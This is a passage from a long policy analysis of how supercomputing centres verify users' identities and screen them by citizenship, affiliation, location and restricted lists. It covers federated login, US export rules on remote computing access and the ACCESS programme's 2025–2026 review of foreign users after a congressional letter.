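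According to ACCESS's *Creating Your Account*, users can log in with a linked GitHub, Google, Microsoft or ORCID account. The university then has no part in the login, just as when they use an ACCESS password. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes an "Identity Provider of Last Resort" on Isambard for people whom MyAccessID doesn't cover.

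Government logins involve identity proofing. NIH accepts Login.gov, the US government's login service, and ID.me, a commercial one. NIH's *Registration Guidance (Login.Gov and ID.me)* adds that users who want controlled data still need an email address from an institution or government, so the login verifies the person's identity and the address indicates their employer. NIH may therefore have better evidence of a researcher's identity from Login.gov than from a university that has never recorded an identity check.

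Europe's national electronic identities could in principle confirm who a person is. People in the Nordic countries use bank-backed logins for many purposes, but according to the Karlsruhe notes, the Dutch system, which nearly everybody there has, works only for government and healthcare. Some countries have not connected their systems to one another's, and some connections work in only one direction. A research cluster with users in thirty countries can't yet rely on these identities.

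People can lack identity documents as well as logins. NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview* tells providers to offer several ways to prove identity, including trusted referees and people who vouch for the applicant. A centre that accepts only a passport will be simpler to run but will turn away some legitimate researchers.

### What strict rules cost a small institution

A large research university can buy a commercial identity-proofing service, but Tracy found that many vendors require a minimum number of checks far above what most institutions need for an incoming class. The personnel office, registrar and ID card desk each check people in their own way and pay for it separately, because one office can't reuse another's result. International students and alumni are harder to check than most. Campuses also complained that they tend to get money for proofing only after something has gone wrong.

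Cheaper identity checks are getting weaker. A participant from Carnegie Mellon University told Internet2's meeting that deepfake video could defeat face checks done over video calls. Germany's academic federation had already had to simplify its assurance requirements because many universities found even those modest requirements too demanding.

Shared purchasing should help. In September 2026 Internet2 announced NET+ Persona, an identity-proofing service that campuses can buy through its collective contracts. It's too early to know whether small colleges can afford it, and it won't help universities in countries that have no similar purchasing group.

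If a cluster required the REFEDS high assurance level, it would mostly exclude people whose universities had not yet done the paperwork. A hostile institution with a competent IT department could easily meet the standard, since it concerns whether people are who they claim to be. This seems to me the best reason not to use assurance levels as a rough substitute for eligibility screening.

### When the university gets it wrong

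A careless university can issue real accounts to fraudsters who enrol under false or stolen names, mainly to collect financial aid. American colleges call them ghost students. Lewis (2026), in *From Ghost Students to Federal Requirements*, reports that attackers now target enrolment, onboarding and account recovery, because a second factor does not stop someone who was given the account. A ghost student's login would carry a valid signature and a university email address, so the cluster's login page would not detect the fraud. However, financial aid fraudsters have little use for a supercomputer, and a PI would still have to add them to a project.

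Attackers can also take over a real person's account. In October 2025 the University of Pennsylvania lost control of systems that held data on alumni and donors. The university blamed impersonation, and the attackers told the news site BleepingComputer that they had taken over one employee's single sign-on account. They wanted donor records, but universities generally use the same kind of account for federated logins. During a takeover, the university's server will sign correct-looking statements about the employee while somebody else is using the account. An attacker who stole the server's private key could sign such statements about every member of the university.

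Sirtfi, the security framework that NERSC made a condition of federated login, mostly concerns how organisations handle security incidents. Members agree to patch their systems, watch for intrusions and be able to suspend a user quickly. They publish a security contact, answer requests for help from other members, and warn them if an incident may have spread. They also keep logs good enough to trace an action to an account, and have users accept a set of rules. Organisations assess their own compliance, as they do for the assurance levels. Sirtfi has no requirements for identity proofing, so a member could have ghost students without breaching it.

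Adoption varies enormously by country, as the October figures from eduGAIN (2025) show:

| Federation | Identity providers | With Sirtfi |
|---|---|---|
| InCommon (US) | 580 | 574 |
| SURFconext (Netherlands) | 193 | 193 |
| DFN-AAI (Germany) | 370 | 58 |
| UK federation | 694 | 33 |
| CARSI (China) | 655 | 1 |

All Dutch universities make the declaration and 95% of British ones do not. This looks like a difference in what each federation requires or encourages, and a missing declaration is weak evidence of bad security. Still, only 35% of identity providers listed a security contact, so cluster staff who spot a stolen account will often have to go through the national federation. The federations can be reached, though they are sometimes slow. In late November 2025, eduGAIN had heard from 61 of its 83 members about their security contacts, and planned to chase the others. GÉANT's figure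 for the year is 81. The eduGAIN committee was also working on a plan called "Rebuilding eduGAIN trust", but judged that it was not the right time for an annual audit.

### Who should do the proofing

InCommon told universities facing NIH's requirements that "this is what federation was made for," and the argument is good. Hale has worked with Priya for years, which is better evidence of identity than ten minutes with a notary. The university can check her once and let dozens of services rely on the result, so fewer organisations hold copies of her passport. The university also finds out when she leaves. Kyle Lewis suspects that many institutions already do more than they realise and could claim a level today if they assessed themselves.

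Centres answer that they bear the consequences when a home institution's identity checks fail. A centre can't inspect the records behind a claim of "high" assurance, and it can't count on most identity providers to send any claim. Alam and colleagues call the lack of controls over assurance one of eduGAIN's main challenges, particularly for supercomputing centres that need strong vetting.

Where a university really does proof identity at the "high" level, the federations have the better case on establishing who the person is. The check is at least as thorough as Oak Ridge's, and the university goes on seeing the person afterwards. But a centre with nationality rules also has to see a passport, or rely on somebody who has seen it and will pass on what was in it. Once the centre's staff are looking at the passport, they have more or less done the proofing themselves, so leaving proofing to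 the universities saves the least effort at the centres that worry most about who their users are.

Europe is trying a middle course, in which the broker verifies users' identities. GÉANT reports that the EuroHPC Federation Platform, whose first phase was due in April 2026, verifies users, including those from outside universities, by validating their passports. One check could then serve every supercomputer on the platform. But the information MyAccessID guarantees to connected services does not include citizenship, so unless that changes, a centre that needs to know a user's citizenship will have to ask for the passport again.

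## How computing centres screen by nationality, affiliation and location

After a centre has done all this and holds a copy of Lindqvist's Swedish passport, someone still has to decide whether Lindqvist may use the machine. People usually call this step nationality screening, but it includes four separate tests: citizenship, employer or affiliation, login location, and a comparison of names with restricted-party lists. These tests can give different results for the same person.

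Centres often combine nationality, affiliation and location in a single clause. NLR's *Appropriate Use Policy*, last updated in February 2026, excludes citizens of Cuba, Iran, Syria, Sudan and North Korea. It also excludes anyone physically in those countries or in Crimea, companies that those countries own or control, and anyone on the sanctions list of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The policy therefore excludes an Iranian in Berlin because of citizenship and a Dane on holiday in Havana because of location.

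### The four tests

| Test | What goes in | Who checks | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | The applicant's own statement, or a passport | The PI, or an office that handles foreign access | Yes, no, or a longer review |
| Affiliation | An employer or university, often taken from the email address | The PI, the body that awards computing time, or an export control officer | A verdict on the organisation, which the centre applies to the person |
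| Location | The network address of the connection, or a stated place of work | Software at login, or the user's own promise | A verdict on one session |
| Name matching | A name, sometimes with a birth date and employer | Screening software, then a member of staff | Possible matches that somebody has to clear |

To check citizenship, most centres start from what the applicant writes on a form, which may leave out a second citizenship. Organisations also count citizenship in different ways. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that US export rules go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Hosting Foreign National Assignees, Users and Visitors* (2025), which governs who may host foreigners on site, also considers country of birth. It bars foreigners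 born in a country that the US designates a state sponsor of terrorism from hosting other foreigners, even after they become citizens of another country. The laboratory also counts US permanent residents as foreign nationals.

An engineer who was born in Tehran and became Swedish in 2015 is Swedish under the export rules, but Iran still counts under Berkeley's hosting rule. At NLR, the outcome depends on whether the engineer is still an Iranian citizen, and the engineer may not be sure.

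An affiliation test checks a user's employer or university against a rule, such as a list of approved institutions or a ban on companies with headquarters in certain countries. The simplest version checks the email address. But people often keep an address after leaving the job, and a researcher with two posts can choose which address to give. Universities can also have several names. Beihang University in Beijing, which is on the US Entity List, is also called the Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, or BUAA, so a clerk who compares only the exact name on the form may miss it.

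Ownership makes screening harder because a listed company may own one that is on no list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, wrote a rule extending some of its lists to such affiliates. In November 2025 it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, unless it extended the suspension (BIS, 2025). A centre that screens a subsidiary has to check whether the rule is in force at the time.

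Some centres admit only connections from networks they know. According to Caltech's *Policies*, users can reach the university's cluster only from the campus network or through its VPN, which connects people elsewhere to that network. This shows that the user has a Caltech login, but it doesn't reliably show whether they are in Pasadena or Lisbon. Other centres, such as NLR, exclude certain countries. A network address gives a rough idea of where a connection enters the internet, which isn't always where the person is. "Physically located" is also vague, since it could mean where somebody lives or where they are that week. A researcher visiting an excluded country for a conference would fail the test only under the second meaning. Federated login doesn't help, because its standard set of attributes doesn't include the user's location.

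The common Chinese surname 张 can be spelled Zhang, Chang or Cheung, depending mostly on where the family adopted the spelling. Screening software that requires an exact match will miss alternative spellings, but looser matching will flag many people who are not on any screening list. If looser matching flags 2% of a centre's 10,000 users, staff have to clear 200 people, quite possibly none of whom is on a list, without the birth dates that would settle most cases.

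The test is probably more useful for checking institutions than individuals. Few people on a sanctions list will apply for an academic computing account under their own names, but a student at a listed university may well give its name without realising that it matters.

### How remote use differs from an export

Export law mainly covers things that move, but when Lindqvist runs a job in Illinois from a desk in Sweden, the machine stays in Illinois. Latham & Watkins summarise three BIS opinions on remote computing. In 2009 BIS advised that a company renting out computing capacity is not the exporter of data that a customer creates there and takes abroad. In 2011 it concluded that such a company doesn't need export licences for its foreign IT staff who can access that data. In 2014 it advised that letting customers use a program online without downloading it is not an export of the program.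 BIS wrote these opinions to answer particular companies' questions, not as a complete set of rules for cloud computing.

So a centre exports nothing merely by lending processors to a foreigner, but it can still export software or technical data. If Lindqvist downloads a controlled program from a shared directory, that is an export to Sweden. If a Swedish postdoc reads controlled source code in Illinois, the law also treats that as an export to Sweden, known as a deemed export.

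Centres handle this mostly by separating the controlled work. According to Wichita State University's *Export Compliance Computing*, applicants for the export-controlled servers on its campus cluster need approval from the department chair and then the university's export control officer. They also take two online courses, normally within two weeks. The university asks green card holders to discuss their situation with the compliance office. Separation isn't always physical. OLCF's *Sensitive Data Rules* warn users that their code may run while foreign nationals are on the same system, and that the centre relies on access restrictions inside the machine.

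Most nationality rules that ordinary users encounter come from other sources. Sanctions restrict dealings with particular people and countries, even when no goods are transferred. The Department of Energy has its own order on foreign nationals' access to its laboratories, and Berkeley's hosting policy implements that order.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its position on remote use of large amounts of computing abroad. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre when the sender knows that the centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing to organisations headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including mainland China and Hong Kong. The rule took effect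 on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre that already supplies this much computing has 90 days to get a licence.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) notes that the rule also covers access through an intermediary. BIS expects chip sellers to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. The rule screens by affiliation, since the data centre has to find out where its customers are headquartered and who owns them, regardless of the individual user's citizenship.

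An academic centre in Europe or Asia that uses American chips could in principle fall under the rule, but an ordinary collaboration would involve far fewer than 760 chips. Export controls matter more immediately to centres in Singapore, because BIS now also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.

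It is unclear whether BIS had the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the supplier ships nothing to the user. BIS had also lobbied for a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one, and then issued the rule without that legislation.

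That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, would let the government control a foreign person's access, over a network, to equipment in another location. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that use of the equipment could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it had not become law by mid-November. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported a push in Congress to add stricter export controls to the year-end defence bill.

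For American campuses, the bill matters more than the new rule. The rule applies to chips that leave the United States or are put to a different use abroad, so it doesn't cover a university cluster in Illinois. The bill covers items under US jurisdiction, which Latham & Watkins take to include everything inside the country. Under the bill, BIS could regulate Lindqvist's login from Sweden, but it would still have to write rules specifying which machines and which foreigners are covered. Until then, an American centre that turns away a Chinese or Iranian researcher is usually applying sanctions, its funder's rules or its own policy, not an export control on the use of its processors.

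### Seven sets of rules

Centres have written quite different rules because the law leaves so much open. The table summarises each organisation's published passage on foreign users, export control or access. A dash means the passage does not include that test, though the centre may apply tests it does not publish.

| Organisation | Citizenship | Affiliation | Location | Restricted-party lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
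| NLR (US) | Bars citizens of five named countries | Bars companies that those countries own or control | Bars anyone in those countries or Crimea | Bars anyone on the OFAC list |
| Idaho National Laboratory, INL (US) | Bars citizens of countries on OFAC's website. Other foreigners need approval | As NLR, for the countries on OFAC's website | Bars anyone in those countries | Bars anyone on the OFAC list |
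| OLCF (US) | Bars applicants from four or five named countries | The user's institution must have a user agreement | Registered network addresses, for sensitive projects only | – |
| Caltech (US) | – | Research with a Caltech affiliation, or sponsored collaborations | Campus network or VPN | – |
| NSCC (Singapore) | Nationals of sanctioned countries should "take note" | Bars people from organisations on the US Unverified List, unless NSCC approves | – | Bars people who are on that list themselves |
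| Isambard (UK) | Left to the project lead's "due diligence" | Email domain must be on an approved list | – | Left to the project lead |
| NASA (US) | Restricts access for Chinese nationals | – | – | – |

INL and NLR both belong to the Department of Energy, and their policies share whole phrases, but INL's *Data Protection Policy* differs in two ways. INL requires foreign users to get approval from its International Access Program, whereas NLR generally permits them whether they connect from the United States or abroad. NLR also names specific countries, whereas INL refers to those "listed on OFAC Website". A fixed list goes out of date, but applicants can read it. OFAC's website describes many kinds of sanctions programmes, some of which target particular people in a country rather than the whole country. An applicant from one of those countries can't tell from INL's wording whether to apply.

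A fixed list of countries can go out of date, as Oak Ridge's has. OLCF's policy guide names Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, as OLCF did in February 2013, but its *PI Agreement* (2024) leaves out Sudan. A Sudanese applicant is therefore barred under the policy that every user must accept, but not under the agreement that the PI signs. Both documents take their countries from a section of the export regulations headed "License Exceptions for Computers". That section is about shipping computers abroad, but OLCF uses it to decide who may log in to one.

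OLCF also forbids any work "on behalf of" nationals of the five countries, whoever runs the job. This is one of the few written rules about who benefits from a job, but OLCF doesn't describe a way of checking compliance. It does check nationality on projects with protected health data or arms-related data, where its staff look up each new user the PI asks to add.

Caltech takes nearly the opposite approach. Anyone who accepts an account agrees not to use the cluster for foreign military purposes, weapons development or computing destined for Country Group D:5. These terms cover the harm governments worry about, and an Iranian chemist working in Pasadena can have an account like anybody else. The weakness is that Caltech relies on users to keep to the agreement.

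In Singapore, NSCC's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2022) relies on American lists, including the Unverified List, which names organisations whose good faith BIS has been unable to confirm. Oddly, the policy doesn't mention the more serious Entity List, which names organisations that BIS considers an actual risk. Read literally, it bars people affiliated with organisations on the Unverified List but has no rule for those on the Entity List. Presumably NSCC's staff check both.

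Access to Britain's AI machines depends mainly on affiliation. A national portal now gives researchers federated access to Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, according to *Interoperable AI Infrastructure Access Portals Across Europe* (2026), the notice of a session at the ISC supercomputing conference. The notice lists the problems that the British, Swiss and European portals share: trusted logins across institutions, accounting across different systems, mixed workloads, and the balance between local control and consistency. It does not list screening users by nationality. In Bristol, the project lead is responsible for that screening, much as ACCESS holds its PIs responsible for the people they add.

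NASA is the clearest example of a bar by citizenship, although most of the detail comes from anonymous sources. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that NASA had shut out Chinese nationals, including those with valid US visas. NASA's press secretary then confirmed to AFP that the agency had restricted their "physical and cybersecurity access to our facilities, materials, and network" (*NASA blocks Chinese citizens from working on space programs*, 2025). Before that, Chinese nationals could contribute as contractors or students, though not as staff. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2025) relayed Bloomberg's account that people lost access to IT systems on 5 September. When AIP's reporters asked how many people the change affected, NASA gave no number. NASA didn't mention its supercomputers, but people without network access presumably can't use them.

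### Five applicants

A hypothetical centre applies strict versions of all four tests. It refuses citizens of China and Iran, anyone who works or studies at an organisation on the Entity List, and logins from China or Iran. It also puts on hold any application in which the applicant's own name resembles one on a restricted-party list. Five fictional people apply, and all of them answer truthfully.

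| Applicant | Citizenship | Affiliation | Location | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farahani: Iranian citizen, lecturer in Sweden, logs in from Sweden, Swedish university email | Refused | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Vogt: German citizen, on a two-year post at a listed Chinese university, in Munich for the summer, with an old Munich university email | Passes | Refused if the form covers every current post. Passes on the email domain | Passes | Passes |
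| Reyes: US citizen, professor in Ohio, spending a month in Shanghai, Ohio university email | Passes | Passes | Refused | Passes |
| Zhang: Canadian citizen, postdoc in Toronto, logs in from Toronto, Canadian university email | Passes | Passes | Passes | Held: a listed person has the same name |
| Chen: Chinese citizen, doctoral student at the same listed university, visiting a British one for a year, British university email | Refused | Refused if the form covers every current post. Passes on the email domain | Passes | Passes |

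Each of the five applicants passes at least one test and fails at least one. A centre that turns away anyone who fails any test loses or delays all five, although only Vogt and Chen have any tie to a listed organisation. If the centre judges affiliation by email domain, as Isambard's approved list does, all five pass the affiliation test and Vogt gets an account without being asked any questions.

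The cases of Vogt and Farahani show why neither rule can replace the other. An affiliation rule is about who can direct the work. Vogt has a German passport, but the Chinese university pays Vogt, sets Vogt's duties and may well have a claim on the results. A citizenship rule is about a country's hold over a person, through family there, a passport to renew or a plan to move back. That hold can last through any number of jobs abroad, so Farahani's Swedish contract doesn't remove it. People can reasonably doubt how much the hold matters for one lecturer in Sweden, but a citizenship rule doesn't allow for that doubt and treats Farahani the same as an officer of the Revolutionary Guard.

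Affiliation seems a better basis for screening than citizenship at most academic centres, because it is more closely related to who sets the task and who receives the output. It is also much easier to get wrong, because the applicant has to name every post and somebody has to recognise each name. A centre can ask to see a document that shows citizenship, which may be part of the reason agencies in a hurry choose it.

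Published rules would sort the five differently again. NLR's would exclude Farahani but admit Chen, Vogt and Reyes, since China isn't among its countries. They would also admit Zhang once somebody had cleared the name. NASA's restriction, as reported, would exclude only Chen. BIS's new rule, if the amounts of computing were large enough, would depend on the university that employs Vogt and would not affect Farahani, even though Iran is in Country Group D:5. Caltech would not object to any of them on these grounds, provided they had a Caltech project and kept their promise about where the computing would go. Chen and Vogt might have to consider carefully whether a calculation for their own university in China would break that promise.

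The answers also change over time. Reyes passes every test after flying home. When Vogt's post ends, the affiliation rule no longer applies, regardless of what Vogt has already sent to colleagues in China. Chen goes back to the listed university, and the British address may keep working for a few months. NLR requires users to renew their agreement every year, and OLCF requires everyone to reapply every year, so a change of job or country can go unnoticed for most of a year unless the user or the PI reports it.

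## The ACCESS review of 2025 and 2026

From summer 2025 to autumn 2026, ACCESS had to apply rules like these to a national system, on machines it does not own and with user records that were often incomplete. Its executive council, where the programme's teams meet representatives of the computing centres and NSF, publishes notes of its meetings. The notes are terse and sometimes garbled, but they record disagreements as well as decisions. No other federated academic system seems to have left as full an account of its attempts to screen users.

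### Institutional addresses and restricted lists

The changes began with a notice on research security that NSF issued on 10 July 2025. By late August, staff were urging PIs to register an email address from their own institution (ACCESS, 2025). A week later, they planned to enforce this by stopping people without an institution from applying for or joining a project, and by making anyone with a personal address update their profile first (ACCESS, *2025-09-02*, 2025).

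ACCESS announced the new rule publicly on 24 September. A PI could not exchange credits, extend the project or add a user while anyone already on the project had an email address that didn't match their institution. In the battery project, a forgotten Gmail address in Sam's profile would have stopped Hale from adding Lindqvist. The rule was an easy way to get PIs to make their own students correct their addresses. ACCESS did not cancel allocations over a mismatched address, so a group that needed nothing more from ACCESS could keep running jobs until its hours ran out.

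On 30 September NSF wrote to the centres whose machines it had paid for. With immediate effect, they had to keep anyone associated with four restricted lists off that equipment. ACCESS already excluded people associated with state sponsors of terrorism, so the notice that ACCESS (2025) put out the next day had five entries:

| List | Kept by | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| State sponsors of terrorism | State Department | Sanctions on a few countries |
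| Entity List | Commerce Department | Organisations and people to whom exports need a licence |
| Executive Order 14032 | Treasury | Chinese companies whose securities Americans may not buy |
| Section 1260H list | Defense Department | Chinese military companies |
| Section 1286 list | Defense Department | Foreign institutions and recruitment programmes that the department considers a risk to US research |

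Two of these lists consist of companies, few of which will ever have users on an academic cluster. The Entity List and the Section 1286 list matter most here because both include universities.

Neither NSF nor ACCESS defined "associated with". The meaning is fairly clear for a university, whose staff and students are associated with it, though former staff may or may not be. It is unclear for a country. Farahani, the Iranian lecturer in Sweden, might count as associated with Iran because of citizenship, or might not because the employer is Swedish, and a PI can't tell which from the ACCESS rule.

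ACCESS had meanwhile audited its users. According to its council notes, *2025-09-30* (2025), it removed eight people because their institutions were on the Entity List. The notes don't name the institutions or their countries, and the list covers organisations in many places, so the eight may not all have come from China. ACCESS did not publish whether any of them had run a job.

The following week, the allocations team obtained an interface that would let its software query the lists directly, according to ACCESS's *2025-10-07* (2025). By then, ACCESS had a written rule, a first audit and the means to automate the next one, while NSF, which had ordered the work, had closed in a government shutdown.

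### The login page as evidence

On 15 January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to NSF's interim director and urged the agency to revoke access for all Chinese entities. He wrote that the committee's staff had searched public sources and found numerous institutions on US restricted lists with approved accounts and login credentials. He named the National University of Defense Technology and all of the "Seven Sons", a group of Chinese universities with long ties to the defence industry. He also named several universities that China's defence-industry administration helps to run, including the University of Science and Technology of China.

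His evidence was a picture of the ACCESS login page and a footnote linking to the CILogon menu where users pick their institution. The caption describes the entries as approved identity accounts. But an entry on that menu shows only that a university belongs to a federation, not that anyone at ACCESS or NSF approved it.

The menu doesn't even show that anyone at the university has an ACCESS ID. Anyone there who did register one would get no computing time until a PI added them to a project, and a researcher in China could not lead a project. The letter treats membership of a federation, an ACCESS ID and permission to use a supercomputer as more or less the same thing.

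ACCESS's *2026-03-17* (2026) records a complaint that weighs against the committee's reading of the menu as a list of approved institutions. At a March 2026 meeting on the NAIRR pilot, smaller American colleges reported that their students could not log in with their college accounts because the colleges do not take part in Internet2. NSF wants these students to use its machines, so a list of approved institutions would probably not leave out their eligible colleges while including a Chinese military university.

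The claim still spread quickly. Reporters from Nextgov/FCW typed "China" into the login page and saw dozens of institutions. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, then wrote that the reporters had verified the committee's findings and that the universities had "standing access". Its brief, *China May Have Accessed U.S. Supercomputing Resources To Fuel Its Military Modernization* (2026), raised the possibility that the United States had paid for Chinese nuclear weapons research. All of this was based on the same login menu. The institute conceded that the extent of access was unclear, and its call for an audit was sensible.

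Moolenaar's requests for records were much better than his evidence. By 6 February he was asking for a list of every Chinese entity with credentials, and a second list of those approved to use computing resources, with each one's project, allocation and centre. He also asked whether any Chinese user had received access while an American applicant was waiting. The second list would have settled the question, but neither NSF nor the committee seems to have published it.

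### Collaborators abroad

The letter also argued, independently of the menu, that a US-based PI could add colleagues in other countries to a project, that there were several ways to get an ACCESS ID, and that some of the machines contain processors that need a licence for export to China. Moolenaar's example was ACES, a cluster at Texas A&M University with Nvidia H100 chips. A professor in Texas could in effect give a colleague in China time on a chip that Nvidia could not ship there without a licence.

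This was mostly legal under the export rules, as the previous section explained, and the administration was itself moving to allow some controlled sales of the newer H200 to China. But the arrangement left a gap because it relied on PIs to know which foreign institutions were on which lists, which a chemistry professor, for example, has little reason to know.

ACCESS's own audit is the best evidence that PIs missed some people from Entity List institutions. Eight had obtained accounts, and ACCESS removed them only when it went looking. These eight account holders are stronger evidence than dozens of names in a menu, though Moolenaar didn't cite them and may not have known of them. The audit also counts in ACCESS's favour, because ACCESS had found the eight and tightened its rules three and a half months before the letter. Moolenaar described the PIs' freedom to add colleagues abroad without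 mentioning the five lists ACCESS had used to restrict it in October.

### What NSF asked for in February

NSF told the ACCESS coordination office about the letter on 26 January. According to ACCESS's *2026-01-26* (2026), NSF also wanted information on people who had gone through special approvals or appeals, by way of the Department of Energy and Oak Ridge. This suggests that exceptions had been made and that NSF did not have the records to hand.

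On 19 February NSF gave ACCESS two weeks to produce plans for a much larger system of checks:

| What NSF wanted | Who would do it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Declare whether the project will include international users | The PI | With every application, whatever its size |
| Name them, give their affiliations and justify including them | The PI | With the application |
| Attest that they are eligible | The PI | With the application |
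| Verify that they are eligible | ACCESS | Before approving the project |
| Certify affiliations and justifications again | The PI | Every year |
| Send NSF a list of all international users | ACCESS | Every six months |
| Match the people on active projects with active accounts on the machines | ACCESS and the centres | Once they agree what "active" means |

The September rules applied only to people with ties to particular countries and organisations. The later rules covered every foreign collaborator, so Lindqvist, whom nobody has reason to suspect, would now need a written justification and a yearly renewal.

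ACCESS's plan for meeting the demands went further by no longer letting PIs add international users themselves. Hale could still add Priya and Sam in a minute. To add Lindqvist, Hale would have to send ACCESS a name, email address, affiliation, ACCESS ID and a reason for the request, then wait for staff to review it. This seems to be the most useful change of the episode, because someone with the lists at hand would check each international user, so access would no longer depend on the PI's good intentions alone.

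The yearly certification addresses the problem of people changing institutions. The six-monthly list adds less than it seems to, because ACCESS would compile it from the same records. If Lindqvist took a post at a listed university a month after Hale's certification, the next list would probably still show the Swedish university unless Lindqvist or Hale had reported the move.

NSF let ACCESS work out the methods but would not change the requirements. ACCESS therefore had to decide who counts as international. ACCESS's *2026-03-03* (2026), the council's notes from 3 March, gives the definition as "exclusively international", which presumably means someone with no American institution. Visiting researchers with a University of Illinois address would then count as domestic users, a risk the allocations team had already recorded.

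### Lists, names and records

In February, ACCESS staff were still checking records by hand against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines lists from several government departments. The allocations team had obtained an interface to automate the checks more than four months earlier.

The state of the records helps explain the delay. Staff worried that the same institution appeared under different names in different lists. The centres also kept their own databases, so a user could pass at ACCESS and fail in Texas, or the reverse, on the same facts.

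One member of the council suggested that NSF certify a list of permitted institutions for everyone to use. A restricted university entered under an unfamiliar spelling would then fail the check instead of slipping through. But the list would also shut out legitimate institutions that nobody had thought to include, such as a small university in Ghana, until somebody applied on their behalf. Another member pointed out that the centres would need an agreed process for changing the list.

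By March the allocations team had concluded that a single list was not feasible, because NSF had given two overlapping instructions that call for different records. It had told the centres to keep out people tied to certain lists, and had told ACCESS to build a process for every international user.

Other users had email addresses that did not match their stated institutions. The council asked staff to review these records systematically, starting with banned institutions, and one member wanted it done at once to avoid later criticism. Some mismatches would be harmless, such as a postdoc who had changed jobs and updated only one of the two fields. From the record alone, ACCESS could not distinguish that postdoc from someone who had given a false employer.

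### Seven hundred users and thirteen hundred

At the council's meeting on 3 March, allocations staff reported more than 700 international users whom they could disable immediately. The council also had a separate count, from the team that keeps usage statistics, of about 1,300 people with Gmail, Hotmail, AOL or Yahoo addresses who had run jobs in the past year. An uncounted group had addresses that matched no known institution.

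The 700 are foreign users, and the 1,300 are users with personal email addresses. The two figures shouldn't be added together, because some people may be in both groups and ACCESS didn't say how many. Neither figure counts people on restricted lists. A physicist in Uppsala might be among the 700, and an American professor who had registered with a Gmail address years earlier would be among the 1,300. The notes don't explain what, besides being international, put somebody in the first group. They therefore don't support a claim that there were 2,000 ineligible foreign users.

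ACCESS still counted about 1,300 people with personal addresses more than five months after it banned such addresses. The September rule explains much of this, since it blocked requests but left accounts open. The count also covered a whole year, so some of the 1,300 may have run their last job before the ban.

The council argued about what to do next. One option was to wait. PIs would soon have to certify their international users every year, and ACCESS was thinking of extending this to all users, which would remove personal addresses at each project's next review. Some thought a yearly check was not enough. One member asked whether ACCESS could defend the position if it appeared in a newspaper, but one of the allocations staff asked whether disabling 700 people's accounts was good user support.

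TACC's experience with a similar change probably influenced the decision. The centre had publicised the change for two weeks beforehand and received about ten support requests straight away. The council approved the plan for NSF on condition that ACCESS began removing people with personal addresses immediately. Under a procedure in place two weeks later, staff would email the users, give them a week, remind them, and then shut down the accounts of those who had not responded.

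This was worth doing even though few of these users probably had any connection with a restricted organisation, because institutions cannot be checked when a user's record shows only a Gmail account. It also had a drawback. ACCESS had already barred retired, self-employed and other unaffiliated scholars from its machines, even as junior members of someone else's project, and many of them are easy to identify and pose no particular risk.

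It is unclear how many accounts ACCESS closed. The agenda in ACCESS's *2026-04-07* (2026) lists non-compliant accounts, but the notes of that meeting record no outcome. Some of the 1,300 will have lost their accounts, and others will simply have entered a different address.

### Accounts that never pass through ACCESS

Even if ACCESS's records were correct, they would not cover everyone on the machines, because the centres own the machines and can open accounts themselves. Centres commonly reserve a share of a machine's time to allocate at their own discretion, and people who receive it do not have to apply to ACCESS. At TACC, PIs are responsible for the people on such accounts.

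On 3 March one council member insisted that all user management had to go through ACCESS. Others asked how ACCESS could stop a centre from adding someone. One of them answered, "We can yell at them," but said ACCESS could not prevent it.

This stemmed from a disagreement about who was responsible. One member expected the government to blame ACCESS no matter who had opened the account, and doubted that NSF would keep funding a programme that could not control its systems. Another replied that ACCESS has no systems, and that the centres had the same duties because NSF had paid for their machines, so they had to take their own precautions. The second view fits NSF's directive of September 2025 better, since NSF addressed it to the centres and tied it to the equipment. But the House committee had written about ACCESS, so ACCESS was at greater risk from a centre's mistake than the centre was.

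Most foreign users would therefore be checked by both ACCESS and the centre, while people on discretionary time would be checked only by the centre. NSF had told the centres that its requirements covered both groups. The council's notes don't show anyone checking whether every centre complied.

Matching the two sets of records, the last of NSF's demands, does help here. TACC began a nightly audit to find and report accounts that did not match ACCESS's records. Other centres first had to agree on what an active user was, and by mid-March they nearly had. Such an audit can find an account missing from ACCESS's records, but not a person who has no account. The council left science gateways, which run jobs for visitors under a shared account, out of scope for the time being, reasoning that these visitors have no direct access to the machines.

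### The committee's verdict in May

On 5 May 2026 the House Select Committee on China said it was satisfied. Its chairman cited NSF's closing of ineligible accounts as proof that oversight works. The reforms the committee listed were stricter disclosure of foreign collaborators, certification that they have no ties to restricted entities, stronger verification by participating institutions, and a review of international users every six months.

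The committee did not say how many users were ineligible or name any of their institutions. The closures may include the eight from September or may all be new. In February the allocations staff had told the council that they had removed the IDs associated with a list and expected to find no more. Those IDs may have belonged to the same people. The statement confirms that ineligible people had held accounts, but not that anyone at the National University of Defense Technology had one, and the committee did not return to that claim.

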